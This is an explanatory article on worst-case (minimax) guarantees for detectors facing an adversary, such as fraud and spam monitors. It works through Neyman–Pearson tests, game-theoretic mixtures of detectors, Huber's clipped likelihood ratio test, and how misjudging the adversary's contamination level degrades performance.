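# Worst-case guarantees for detectors facing an adversary, and what they promise when the model of the adversary is wrong

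## What does a worst-case guarantee for a detector say?

A detector is a rule that decides whether data are normal or come from an adversary, meaning someone who wants to get something past the rule. Examples include spam filters, fraud monitors, programs that look for tampering in photographs, and biometric systems that check whether a voice or fingerprint belongs to the right person. A worst-case guarantee is a theorem that the detector's error does not exceed a stated figure as long as the adversary stays within a stated range of behaviour. Statisticians also call it a minimax guarantee, because the best detector in this sense minimises the maximum error an adversary can cause.

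Most evidence about a detector comes from attacks already tried, but an adversary can always try another. A minimax guarantee also covers untried attacks, provided they fall within the assumed range. The theory behind it combines hypothesis testing, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed in the years up to 1933, with game theory, whose central theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928.

### Two ways to be wrong

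A detector's false-alarm rate is the probability that it flags data when the data are normal, and its miss rate is the probability that it passes data when the data come from the adversary. Neither rate depends on how common attacks are. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% that screens a million normal messages a day will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, whether it also screens one attack or a thousand.

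The false-alarm rate or the miss rate is nearly useless alone as a measure of a detector's quality. Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, note that a rule which always gives the same answer lowers one error at the expense of the other. Comparing detectors therefore requires deciding how to weigh false alarms against misses. A defender who knows how often attacks occur would naturally minimise the overall probability of error, which is the Bayesian approach. A defender who doesn't know this can cap the false-alarm rate and look for the detector with the lowest miss rate within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, and most of the theory of worst-case detection builds on it.

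Suppose for now that the defender knows exactly how both normal and adversarial data behave. Tabri (2026), in *A Partial-Matching Proof of the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, works an example small enough to follow by hand. The data consist of a single symbol, a, b or c, with these probabilities:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal source | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Adversary | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 1 | 2.5 |

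The likelihood ratio here is the probability of the data under the adversary hypothesis divided by their probability under the normal hypothesis. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that, for any ceiling on the false-alarm rate, a detector that compares this ratio to some threshold has the lowest possible miss rate. The detector flags the data when the ratio is above the threshold, passes them when it is below, and flags them with a fixed probability when it equals the threshold.

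A symbol's likelihood ratio is how much flagging it raises the detection rate for each unit it adds to the false-alarm rate. Flagging c adds 0.5 to the detection rate and 0.2 to the false-alarm rate, so its ratio is 2.5. The ratio is 1 for b and 0.4 for a. A defender who wants the most detection therefore flags c first, then b, then a, until the false-alarm rate reaches the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling on false alarms is 35%. Flagging c alone gives a false-alarm rate of 20%, and always flagging b as well would raise it to 50%. The detector therefore always flags c and flags b at random half the time, which brings the false-alarm rate to exactly 35%. The miss rate is also 35%, made up of the 20% of adversarial data that are a's and half of the 30% that are b's. Without randomising, the best option under the same ceiling is to flag c alone, which misses 50%. Randomising is thus useful even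 before any adversary has made a choice.

### The least possible sum of the two errors

How well could any detector do on these two distributions? Write R for the set of outcomes that a detector flags, P₀(R) for the probability of R under normal data and P₁(R) for its probability under the adversary. The false-alarm rate is P₀(R) and the miss rate is 1 − P₁(R), so the two add up to

1 − [P₁(R) − P₀(R)].

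The detector minimizes the sum by making the bracket as large as possible, so it flags every outcome that is more probable under the adversary than under normal data. The bracket's largest possible value is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The smallest possible sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate is therefore one minus this distance. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) has the proof for general distributions. Randomized detectors cannot achieve a smaller sum either.

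In the three-symbol example the best set is c alone, the total variation distance is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the least sum of errors is 0.7. The sum is the same whether the detector flags b or passes it, so its two error rates can be 20% and 50%, 35% and 35%, or 50% and 20%. Tabri gets the same number by adding up the probability that the two distributions share, which is 0.2 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.2 on c. Data in the shared part are equally likely to come from either source, so no detector can tell which one produced them.

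A perfect detector exists if the total variation distance is 1, but if it is 0, no detector does better than a coin flip that ignores the data, because the two error rates always add up to 1. More data can lower this sum. In Tabri's example, the smallest possible sum falls from 0.70 to 0.61 with two independent symbols from the same source, and under the classical theory the errors shrink exponentially as the number of observations grows.

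### There is a detector such that, for every adversary

All of this takes the adversary's distribution as fixed, but adversaries can choose it. In the model of Yasodharan and Loiseau, a normal user always generates data from one distribution, while an attacker picks a distribution from a set, called the adversary class here. A minimax guarantee is a theorem that there is one detector whose error is at most v against every adversary in the class. The theorem has to specify whether the error is the miss rate under a limit on false alarms or a weighted sum of the two rates.

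The order of the two phrases changes the strength of the claim. "There is a lock that stops every burglar" is a far stronger claim than "for every burglar there is a lock that stops him", because the householder can fit the one lock without knowing who is coming. Developers can confuse the two kinds of claim in practice. Suppose a developer trains a separate detector against each known attack and reports that each one catches its own attack 95% of the time. That result supports only the weaker claim, because the defender would have to know which attack was coming to choose the right detector.

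The minimax criterion in statistics comes from Abraham Wald. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, traces it to a 1939 paper in which Wald sought a way to choose a statistical rule without assuming prior probabilities for the possible states of the world. Without those probabilities, a rule's risk (its expected loss) cannot be averaged over the states, and Wald thought it reasonable to pick the rule whose maximum risk is smallest. After von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, Wald saw that the statistician's problem had the same structure as one of their two-person games, with Nature as the other player.

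In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) assumes that the unknown distribution belongs to some class, and he calls that class "a datum of the decision problem". The statistician must supply the class before doing the minimax calculation, and cannot use the calculation to check it.

### A game with two detectors

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other player's loss. Detection is zero-sum if the adversary wants to maximize the miss rate and the defender wants to minimize it. This is the usual formulation in the research that *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) builds on.

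Take a defender who owns two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, so that only misses matter, and an adversary who knows two attacks. The miss rates are:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| Detector 2 | 50% | 20% | 50% |

If the defender must settle on one detector and the adversary can find out which, detector 2 is the safer choice, and it guarantees a miss rate of at most 50%. If the adversary instead had to commit to an attack first and the defender could see it, the defender would use detector 1 against attack A and detector 2 against attack B, and the miss rate would never exceed 20%. The two bounds differ only because the order of moves is reversed.

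In Wikipedia's *Wald's maximin model*, the decision maker moves first and the opponent responds knowing the decision in full, whereas in the classic zero-sum game neither player knows the other's choice. For a detector, it is prudent to assume that the defender moves first, because the adversary can study the detector at leisure while it is in use.

The defender can still get the worst-case miss rate below 50% by choosing a detector at random for each input. Let p be the probability of using detector 1. The average miss rate is 0.5 − 0.4p against attack A and 0.2 + 0.4p against attack B. Raising p lowers the first rate and raises the second, so the worst case is smallest where the two are equal, at p = 3/8. The miss rate is then 35% against either attack, so the adversary gains nothing by knowing p.

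No other mixture improves on this. If the adversary tosses a fair coin between A and B, the average miss rate is 35% for detector 1 (half of 10% plus half of 60%) and 35% for detector 2 (half of 50% plus half of 20%), so it is 35% for any mixture of them. This makes 35% both the lowest miss rate the defender can guarantee and the highest the adversary can force. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that these two figures are equal in every zero-sum game with finitely many moves once both players may randomise, so moving second is no longer an advantage.

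That holds only if the player who moves second sees the probabilities and not the outcome of the draw. Suppose the adversary can tell which detector is running, perhaps because one of them is slower. It sends attack B when detector 1 is on and attack A when detector 2 is on, and the average miss rate becomes 3/8 × 60% + 5/8 × 50%, or just under 54%. This is worse than using detector 2 all the time. A randomised guarantee therefore depends on keeping the outcome of the draw secret. It is also an average over the draws, so when the draw selects detector 1, attack B still gets through 60% of the time.

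### A third attack

If there is also an attack C that both detectors miss 90% of the time, every mixture of the two detectors misses C 90% of the time too. The best guarantee against all three attacks is therefore a miss rate of at most 90%.

The 3/8 mixture still misses at most 35% of attacks when the adversary can choose only between A and B, so the earlier calculation was correct. But the defender's adversary has a third attack, which the theorem doesn't cover. Rechecking the algebra would not reveal this problem. Testing the detectors against A and B wouldn't either, because the tests would confirm the 35%.

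A detector's worst-case guarantee depends on assumptions about the class of adversaries, their goals, the distribution of normal data and the form of the classifier. The model is misspecified when the truth lies outside these assumptions. The assumptions do not all fail in the same way.

In attack C, the adversary class fails completely. The class can also be slightly wrong, as when a theorem allows the adversary to alter some share of the data and the true share is a little larger. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) describe a model as misspecified in this sense in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*.

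A mistake about the adversary's goals is often less serious than it sounds, because the 35% bound covers both attacks A and B, whatever the adversary wants. The defender may still miss more attacks than necessary. If attack B is so expensive that no adversary would use it, detector 1 alone would have a miss rate of 10%, 25 points lower than the mixture's. Yasodharan and Loiseau include such costs in the game and recover the ordinary minimax problem when every attack is free. The mistake is more serious when the adversary wants to cause so many false alarms that the staff stop reading them, because a bound on the miss rate doesn't limit false alarms.

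The distribution of normal data can drift even without an adversary. In the three-symbol example, normal users might begin to produce c more often and a less often, so that the probabilities of a, b and c become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The false-alarm rate of the detector that always flags c and flags b half the time would then rise from 35% to 45%. In most applications, nobody knew the original distribution exactly either. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) states that when a detector has to learn from data, the Neyman–Pearson test "cannot be computed", because it requires distributions that the learner does not know.

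Finally, the guarantee depends on the form of the classifier. The lemma picks the best of all possible rules, but real detectors come from a much narrower set. The three-symbol example was a mild case: a detector that cannot randomize misses 50% under a ceiling where the theoretical optimum misses 35%. A neural network trained to approximate the likelihood ratio is a different function from the likelihood ratio and can have a different worst case. A bound proved for the ideal rule does not carry over to the network merely because the two agree on most inputs.

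### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The standard complaint about Wald's criterion is that it is too pessimistic. It judges a rule by the state of the world in which the rule performs worst, however improbable that state may be, even though nature is not an adversary. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, listed minimax rules among "ill-founded frequentistic devices", though he was objecting there to the whole school of statistics that does without personal probabilities. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, reports that the criterion still dominates robust optimisation, the branch of mathematics that plans for uncertain inputs, despite "its obvious limitations" and continuing criticism.

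The complaint has less force when the opponent is a detector's adversary rather than Nature, because the adversary really is looking for the weak spot, but it still applies. With attack C in the class, detector 1, detector 2 and every mixture of them have the same worst case of 90%, so the minimax criterion gives the defender no reason to prefer any of them. If A and B are the attacks that mostly occur, the 3/8 mixture is plainly the most useful, but the criterion does not take this into account. Enlarging the adversary class for safety can therefore leave the defender with a true guarantee that does not help in choosing a detector.

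One reply is to use the defender's partial knowledge. A prior is a probability distribution over the possibilities, held before seeing the data, and Wald wanted to avoid naming one. But a defender who cannot name a single prior may still rule many out. Under the Gamma-minimax principle, which Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed in the early 1950s, the defender specifies a set of priors, Γ, and chooses the rule whose average error is smallest under the worst prior in the set. This is Wald's criterion when Γ contains every prior and the Bayesian approach when Γ contains just one.

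Suppose the defender has reason to believe that C makes up at most a tenth of attacks, perhaps because it takes rare skill, but knows nothing about the split between A and B. The worst prior then puts a tenth on C and the rest on whichever of A and B the detector handles less well. The average miss rate is 63% for detector 1, 54% for detector 2 and 40.5% for the 3/8 mixture, which is again the best available. With this one additional assumption, the criterion can again be used to distinguish between the detectors.

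That assumption, like the others, can be wrong. If C makes up half of all attacks, the mixture misses at least 62.5% of attacks. A prior over an adversary's moves is also less reliable than a prior over the weather, because an adversary who discovers that C gets through nine times out of ten has good reason to learn the skill.

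## How is the best worst-case detector found when the possible adversaries are known?

The 3/8 mixture was calculated from a table with two detectors and two attacks. Most adversary classes contain infinitely many distributions, so nobody can write out the table. The statistician Peter Huber solved one important case in 1965. He assumed that the defender's models of normal data and attack data are both roughly right, and that reality can depart from each by a limited amount. The best worst-case detector is then the ordinary likelihood ratio test with a fixed limit on how much any single observation can count in either direction.

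With several independent observations, the ordinary test multiplies their likelihood ratios and compares the product to a threshold. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single factor close to zero or infinity can upset the product. Suppose one type of record turns up once in 10,000 normal records and once in 100 fraudulent ones. One such record multiplies the evidence for fraud by 100, and it takes a dozen records with a ratio of 2/3 to cancel it. If a software update starts producing the same record by accident, a fraud monitor using this test will flag honest customers on what looks like strong evidence.

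### Two kinds of contamination

Let P₀ be the defender's model of normal data, P₁ the model of attack data, and ε the contamination level. Huber considered two ways each real distribution could differ from its model.

Under additive contamination, also called Huber contamination, the real distribution has the form (1 − ε)P + εH, where H can be any distribution. Each observation comes from the model P with probability 1 − ε and from H with probability ε. Under total variation contamination, the real distribution can be any distribution within a total variation distance of ε from P.

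Suppose a monitor sorts records into "ordinary" and "odd", and its models put the probability of an odd record at 0.1 for normal data and 0.4 for attacks. With additive contamination of 0.05, the true probability of an odd record lies between 0.095 and 0.145 for normal data and between 0.38 and 0.43 for attacks. With total variation contamination of 0.05, the ranges widen to 0.05–0.15 and 0.35–0.45. Saha and Ramdas (2024) note in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* that the total variation class is strictly larger in general too.

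Additive contamination replaces records without regard to what they are, so at 5% it removes only one in twenty of the odd ones. An attacker who can pick out odd records and disguise them as ordinary could use the whole 5% on them and hide one in eight. A defender who expects disguise should assume total variation contamination.

Both definitions apply to normal data as well as attack data. Contaminated normal data might come from faulty equipment, unusual customers, or an adversary who plants odd records to set off false alarms.

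### Finding the least favourable pair

The least favourable pair is the normal distribution and the attack distribution, one from each class, that are hardest to tell apart. In the example, this pair is easy to guess. The normal distribution has as many odd records as possible and the attack distribution has as few as possible, within the limits of their classes.

| | Ordinary | Odd |
|---|---|---|
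| Normal, as modelled | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Attack, as modelled | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| Worst normal distribution | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Worst attack distribution | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.76 | 2.33 |

With more symbols, the adversary has to decide where to put the probability it can move. Under the normal hypothesis it shifts ε from the symbols with the lowest likelihood ratios to those with the highest, and under the attack hypothesis it shifts ε the other way. It spreads these changes so that all the symbols at the top end up with the same ratio, c″, and all those at the bottom end up with the same ratio, c′:

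c″ = (P₁(A) − ε) / (P₀(A) + ε)

c′ = (P₁(B) + ε) / (P₀(B) − ε)

Here A is the set of symbols whose original ratio is above c″, and B is the set whose original ratio is below c′. Symbols in between keep their modelled probabilities. The new likelihood ratio is therefore the old one with a ceiling at c″ and a floor at c′, called the clipped or censored likelihood ratio. In the example, c″ = 0.35/0.15 = 2.33 and c′ = 0.65/0.85 = 0.76. Additive contamination has different formulas but also clips the ratio, with limits of 2.62 and 0.73.

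Two symbols are too few to show what clipping does, so we split "odd" into two types. The common type has probability 0.0999 in normal data and 0.39 in attacks, and the rare type has probability 0.0001 and 0.01. Their ratios, 3.9 and 100, are both above the ceiling, and their combined probabilities are the same as before, so both ratios are clipped to 2.33. The clipped detector therefore treats the two types as equally strong evidence. This is reasonable if 5% of the data can be anything, because records with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the model could come almost entirely from contamination.

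Huber noted a drawback, because the few observations that disagree with the rest might be "a prime source of information for improving the theoretical model". For a defender, the strangest records may well be the attack, and the clipped detector gives them no extra weight, so there is good reason to have someone look at them separately.

### Why it is enough to beat the worst pair

One detector observes a single record and flags it if it is odd. Under every normal distribution in the total variation class, the probability of an odd record is at most 0.15, so the false-alarm rate is at most 15%. Under every attack distribution in the class, that probability is at least 0.35, so the miss rate is at most 65%. The two error rates add up to at most 80%.

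No detector can guarantee a smaller sum, because the class includes the worst pair. The total variation distance between the two distributions in that pair is 0.2, so any detector's error probabilities on it add up to at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With exact models, the minimum was 0.7.

The general argument uses stochastic dominance. One random quantity dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given level. The clipped ratio under the worst normal distribution dominates the ratio under every other normal distribution in the class, and the ratio under every other attack distribution dominates the ratio under the worst one. So the false-alarm rate is highest at the worst normal distribution and the miss rate is highest at the worst attack distribution, whatever threshold the defender picks. The clipped test is also the best possible test between those two distributions, by the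 Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Because the same pair is worst at every threshold, the defender can find it before deciding how to weigh false alarms against misses. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Robust inference* accordingly describes Huber's result as an extension of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, in which the clipped test has the highest worst-case detection rate of any test that keeps the worst-case false-alarm rate within a set limit.

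Dominance also holds for many observations. To show this, we can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each record and use it to generate two sequences. In the worst-case sequence, which follows the worst normal distribution, a record is odd if its number is below 0.15. If the true rate of odd records is 0.08, a record in the true sequence is odd if its number is below 0.08. Both sequences have the right probabilities, and every record that is odd in the true sequence is also odd in the worst-case one. The product of clipped ratios is therefore never higher in the true sequence, so a false alarm is never more likely there. The same construction with the inequalities reversed covers misses.

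*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) states that if a pair satisfies the dominance condition for one observation, it is least favourable for any finite number of independent observations.

### The cost in observations

An increase in the error sum from 0.7 to 0.8 looks mild, but the defender needs more than twice as much data to make up for it. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions P and Q gives a good estimate of the cost:

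H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes. H² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. For n independent observations, the sum of square roots is raised to the nth power, giving (1 − H²)ⁿ. The least possible sum of errors is at most this number and at least half its square.

In the example, H² is 0.0652 for the modelled distributions and 0.0276 for the least favourable pair, about 2.4 times smaller. The number of observations needed grows by about the same factor. By the upper bound, 69 observations are enough to bring the error sum below 1% with exact models, and 165 with contamination. The number grows because it is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two rates of odd records. Contamination shrinks that gap from 0.3 to 0.2, which alone accounts for a factor of 2.25.

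For large n, the errors shrink roughly like e^(−nE), and E is the error exponent. Its value depends on which error the defender cares about. For the sum of both errors, Herman Chernoff showed that E is the largest value, over λ between 0 and 1, of

−log Σ P(x)^λ Q(x)^(1−λ).

Setting λ to ½ gives −log(1 − H²), which is why the Hellinger distance works so well here. In the example, Chernoff's exponent, computed with natural logarithms, falls from 0.068 to 0.028, again by a factor of about 2.4.

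A defender who fixes a ceiling on false alarms and only wants fewer misses gets a larger exponent. According to Stein's lemma, the miss rate then shrinks at a rate given by the relative entropy of the normal distribution with respect to the attack distribution:

D(P₀‖P₁) = Σ P₀(x) log(P₀(x)/P₁(x))

In the long run, the miss rate falls exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate of 0.226 per observation if the models are exact and 0.101 if the least favourable pair is the true one. Ten more observations therefore cut the miss rate to about a tenth of its previous value in the first case, but only to about 36% of it in the second.

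### When no least favourable pair exists

In 1973, Huber and Volker Strassen found a general condition under which such a pair exists. An event's upper probability is the highest probability that any distribution in the class gives it. These upper probabilities form a 2-alternating capacity if adding an outcome to an event never raises its upper probability by more than adding the same outcome to a smaller event inside it. A least favourable pair exists, subject to some technical conditions, when both classes have this property and each contains every distribution whose probabilities never exceed the class's upper probabilities.

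Raising the detector's threshold shrinks the set of outcomes it flags, so the sets for different thresholds are nested. The 2-alternating property matters because it ensures that a single distribution can reach the upper probability on all of these sets at once. Contamination is a simple case, because once the adversary has put its extra ε of probability into the smallest set, every larger set contains it too.

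Least favourable pairs also exist for classes based on the Prohorov distance, which allows both small errors in the measured values and a small share of gross errors. *Robust hypothesis testing for bounded classes of probability densities* gives the pair explicitly when the class consists of all densities between an upper and a lower curve.

The pair can fail to exist even for an ordinary class. Managoli and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing*, give an example with three symbols, a, b and c. Attacks produce each with probability 1/3, and the normal distribution can be (0, ¼, ¾), (½, 0, ½) or any mixture of the two. A detector that flags a and b has its highest false-alarm rate, 50%, at (½, 0, ½). A detector that flags only b has its highest rate, 25%, at (0, ¼, ¾). No normal distribution is the worst for both detectors. Each way of weighting the errors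 still has a best worst-case detector, but the distribution it has to guard against depends on the weights.

The best-known failure involves neighbourhoods based on relative entropy, which contain every distribution whose relative entropy with respect to the model is below some limit. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (2007) studies this kind of class. The class suits a defender who worries more about an imprecise model than about gross errors, because it excludes the abrupt spikes that Huber's classes allow. However, Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, explains that a minimax test for one observation may need to randomise, and that such tests usually lose their guarantee when the defender combines several observations. Observations are combined by multiplying their likelihood ratios, and this product does not include the information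 in a randomised decision.

In such cases, only an asymptotic guarantee is available. The defender finds the pair of distributions with the smallest error exponent and builds the likelihood ratio test for that pair. This test has the best worst-case exponent, but it may not be the best test for any particular number of observations.

*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* connects this to Huber's theory. Gül proves that if the asymptotic problem has a unique solution, any test that is minimax for every finite sample size is the same as the asymptotic test. This is because a pair of distributions that satisfies the dominance condition is the closest pair in the two classes by a whole family of measures, including relative entropy and the squared Hellinger distance. Solving the asymptotic problem means finding the closest pair by one of these measures, so if only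 one pair is closest by that measure, it must be Huber's.

The defender can therefore solve the asymptotic problem, which has standard equations, and obtain the finite-sample test from the solution. Gül uses this method to extend Huber's total variation result to different contamination levels for normal and attack data, which is useful because defenders usually know their normal data much better than attack data. But the theorem doesn't show that a finite-sample test exists. For relative-entropy classes, the method still produces a test, but its guarantee is only asymptotic.

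All these classes limit the distribution the data come from. An adversary who sees the observation and then alters it needs a different model. Jin and Lai, in *Adversarially Robust Hypothesis Testing*, let the adversary move each observation a limited number of places along a list of symbols. For a single observation and equally likely hypotheses, von Neumann's theorem still applies, and the best detector is the likelihood ratio test against the best attack. In their ten-symbol example, an adversary who can move observations by one place raises the lowest achievable error rate to 40%. An adversary who can move them by two places can make normal and attack data identical, which raises the error rate to 50%.

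### An adversary who watches the data

So far the adversary has picked one distribution and kept to it. An adaptive adversary picks a new distribution for each observation, after seeing all the earlier observations. It might behave well until the detector's running total is low, and then take more risks.

When a least favourable pair exists, the adversary gains nothing by varying the rate of odd records in response to anything that has happened so far. The argument with the random numbers still holds if the rate is 0.08 for one record and 0.14 for the next. As long as the rate never exceeds 0.15, every odd record in the true sequence is also odd in the worst-case one.

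Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, proved a more general result that needs no such pair. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes, and that the normal class and the attack class are both closed and convex. Convex means that the class contains every mixture of its members. Then, with a fixed ceiling on false alarms, the best exponent for the miss rate against an adaptive adversary is

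min D(p‖q),

where p ranges over the normal class and q over the attack class, provided this minimum is finite. It is the same exponent as for an adversary who simply plays the closest pair, p\* and q\*, every time. The detector that achieves it is the likelihood ratio test between p\* and q\*. A companion theorem gives the same kind of result for the sum of the two errors, with Chernoff's exponent in place of relative entropy.

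Brandão and colleagues use a coin to show why convexity matters. The defender must decide whether the coin is fair or has a probability of heads of either 1/3 or 2/3. If the biased coin stays the same throughout, the defender only has to count heads. But an adversary who can switch coins between tosses can pick one of the two with equal probability each time, without looking at earlier results, and the tosses are then distributed exactly like those of a fair coin. Any loss to the defender therefore comes from letting the distribution change between tosses, rather than from letting the adversary see the results. A defender with a list of known attacks should plan for all mixtures of them, because an adversary who can switch between attacks can produce any mixture.

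The running example illustrates both parts of the proof that the adversary gains so little by watching the data. The detector adds up log(p\*/q\*), which is 0.268 for an ordinary record and −0.847 for an odd one, so a high total is evidence of normal data. If the data are normal, the total rises by an average of at least 0.101 per record whichever distribution the adversary picks, because fewer odd records would make the increase larger. Random fluctuations around this average cancel out over time, even when each choice depends on the past. The total therefore almost certainly grows by about 0.101 per record or more, and false alarms become rare.

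The product of the ratios p\*/q\*, rather than the sum of their logarithms, gives a bound on the chance of missing an attack. The ratio is 1.31 for an ordinary record and 0.43 for an odd one. Its average is exactly 1 when 35% of records are odd, and lower when more are. An adversary who adapts to earlier records still cannot raise the product's expected value above 1, just as a gambler cannot expect to finish with more than the initial stake by choosing cleverly among games with no favourable odds. The chance that the product reaches any positive number K is therefore at most 1/K. An attack gets past the detector only if the product reaches about e^(0.101n), so the chance of a miss is at most about e^(−0.101n).

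This theorem is about rates, and it can be a poor guide to how much data a detector needs. Suppose the defender wants at most 5% false alarms and sets the threshold at about half the expected total. The inequality in the proof guarantees this only after about 23,000 observations, while a direct calculation for the worst normal distribution gives about 170. Where no least favourable pair exists, such a direct calculation may not be available.

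Saha and Ramdas use the gambling argument in the opposite direction to bound the probability of a false alarm for any amount of data. They note that Huber did not explain how to set the thresholds for a chosen false-alarm rate. In the example, if the data are normal, the product of the clipped ratios in favour of attack has an expected value of at most 1, however the contamination adapts. The probability that the product ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5%, even if the defender checks it after every record and can stop at any time. Under the worst attack distribution, the logarithm of the product rises by 0.12 per record on average, so the product takes roughly 25 records to reach 20. The test can raise an alarm but never declares the data normal.

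### A detector with little memory

Most of these detectors keep an exact running total, but a device that handles a lot of traffic may have room for only a few bits per connection. Managoli and Prabhakaran consider a detector with S states that moves between them by a fixed, possibly randomized rule. The adversary sees all earlier observations and states, and chooses the next distribution from a closed convex class.

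Such a detector works like a counter with a top and a bottom. Evidence of an attack moves it up a step, and evidence of normal data moves it down. Once it reaches either end, it rarely leaves, so it spends nearly all its time at one end or the other. It reports an attack at the top and normal data at the bottom. With a fixed number of steps, the long-run error cannot fall below a certain level, however many observations the detector receives. Adding steps lowers that level.

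That level depends on γ. For each pair of one normal and one attack distribution, the highest likelihood ratio of attack to normal times the highest ratio of normal to attack gives a product, and γ is the smallest such product over all pairs. The lowest worst-case error with S states is at least 1/(1 + γ^((S−1)/2)), and Managoli and Prabhakaran construct a detector that gets at least that low with one extra state. The lowest error therefore shrinks exponentially as states are added, with exponent ½ log γ, and an adaptive adversary cannot change this exponent. If a least favourable pair exists, the lower bound is exact.

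In the running example, γ is 4 × 1.5 = 6 with exact models and 2.33 × 1.31 = 3.05 with contamination. Keeping the long-run error below 1% requires seven states with exact models and ten with contamination. For the three-symbol example that has no least favourable pair, γ is 4, and the best worst-case error with ten states is between 0.19% and 0.23%. In that example, the best rule for the middle states moves the counter up every time it sees b but only a third of the time when it sees a. Any rule that has a fixed move for each symbol (up, down or stay) has a strictly worse exponent.

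As with the 3/8 mixture, the guarantee holds only if the adversary does not know the random draws in advance. Managoli and Prabhakaran do not establish how much worse the detector performs if the adversary knows them. The guarantee is for the average error over an unlimited run, and they give no bound on how long the detector takes to reach it.

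## What happens when the assumed set of adversaries is slightly wrong?

The limits on Huber's clipped detector depend on the contamination level, which the defender has to guess in practice. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that a small error in this guess can cause a disproportionately large loss of performance. Guessing slightly too high can multiply the number of observations the defender needs, while guessing slightly too low can make the detector useless, with error rates that add up to nearly 1 however much data it receives.

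### One symbol with nearly all the evidence

Their example has three symbols and a small number ε:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Attack | 1/2 − 10ε | 1/2 + 8ε | 2ε |

Let ε be 0.0001. Symbol 3 appears in one of every 5,000 attack records and never in normal data, so a single appearance proves an attack. The other two symbols provide very little evidence, because their probabilities are 49.9% and 50.08% under attack and 50% each in normal data. Symbol 3 accounts for 99.6% of H², the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions, which roughly determines how much data a detector needs.

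Now suppose the adversary can use total variation contamination at a level of 0.0001. In attack data, it changes half of the 3s to 1s. In normal data, it replaces a few 1s with 3s. Symbol 3 then has a probability of 0.0001 under both hypotheses, so it can't help the defender distinguish them. The defender has to rely on symbols 1 and 2, whose probabilities now differ by only 0.0008 between the hypotheses.

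An adversary with a slightly lower level can't quite finish the job:

| Contamination level | Probability of 3, normal | Probability of 3, attack | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | 5,000 |
| 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 36,000 |
| 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.00011 | 600,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1,560,000 |

The last column is 1/(2H²) for the least favourable pair, which gives the required number of observations only up to a constant factor. In each row, the defender needs two to three times the number listed to bring the sum of the two error rates below 10%.

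### Guessing too high

A defender who knows only that the level lies between 0.00009 and 0.0001 has to plan for 0.0001, because the larger class contains the smaller one. The best worst-case detector for that level gives symbol 3 no weight. If the true level is 0.00009, the defender collects 2.6 times as much data as someone who knew the level would need.

The penalty grows as ε shrinks. If the adversary's level falls short of ε by a small amount δ, then 2H² is approximately

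δ²/ε + 64ε².

The first term comes from symbol 3 and the second from the other two symbols. With ε = 0.000001 and a true level 10% below ε, the defender needs about 99 million observations. If the defender plans for the full ε, it needs 15.6 billion, nearly 160 times as many.

Vallinayagam and colleagues state the general result for a shortfall of δ = ε^(1+t), where t is any number between 0 and ½. The required sample size is of order 1/ε² at level ε and 1/ε^(1+2t) at level ε − δ. As ε shrinks, the relative difference between the levels goes to zero, but the ratio of the sample sizes grows like a power of 1/ε, which they call a polynomial jump.

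The jump also occurs if symbol 3 has probability ε in normal data and 3ε under attack, so it does not depend on 3 being impossible in normal data. Therefore, no general method can turn a detector that withstands a level of ε into one that withstands 1.01ε using only a fixed multiple of the data.

### Guessing too low

Suppose the defender believes the level is 0.00005, builds the likelihood ratio test for the least favourable pair at that level, and flags the data when the total log likelihood ratio is at least zero. After 100,000 observations, the defender expects about 4% false alarms and 5% misses in the worst case.

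If the level is really 0.0001 and the adversary plays the least favourable pair for that level, the detector flags about 58% of normal runs and misses about 39% of attacks. More data doesn't help, because the miss rate tends to 0 but the false-alarm rate tends to 1. After five million observations, the detector flags about 96% of normal runs.

The detector treats symbol 3 as three times as likely under attack, so each 3 adds log 3, or 1.10, to its running total. In normal data, the other two symbols lower the total by an average of 0.000101 per observation. If 3s occur at the rate the defender allowed for, 0.00005, they add back only 0.000055, so the total falls on average. At a rate of 0.0001, they add back 0.000110, so it rises.

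A higher threshold could still separate the two hypotheses, because the total rises slightly faster under attack (0.0000112 per observation) than with normal data (0.0000085). But a defender would need to know the true level to choose that threshold.

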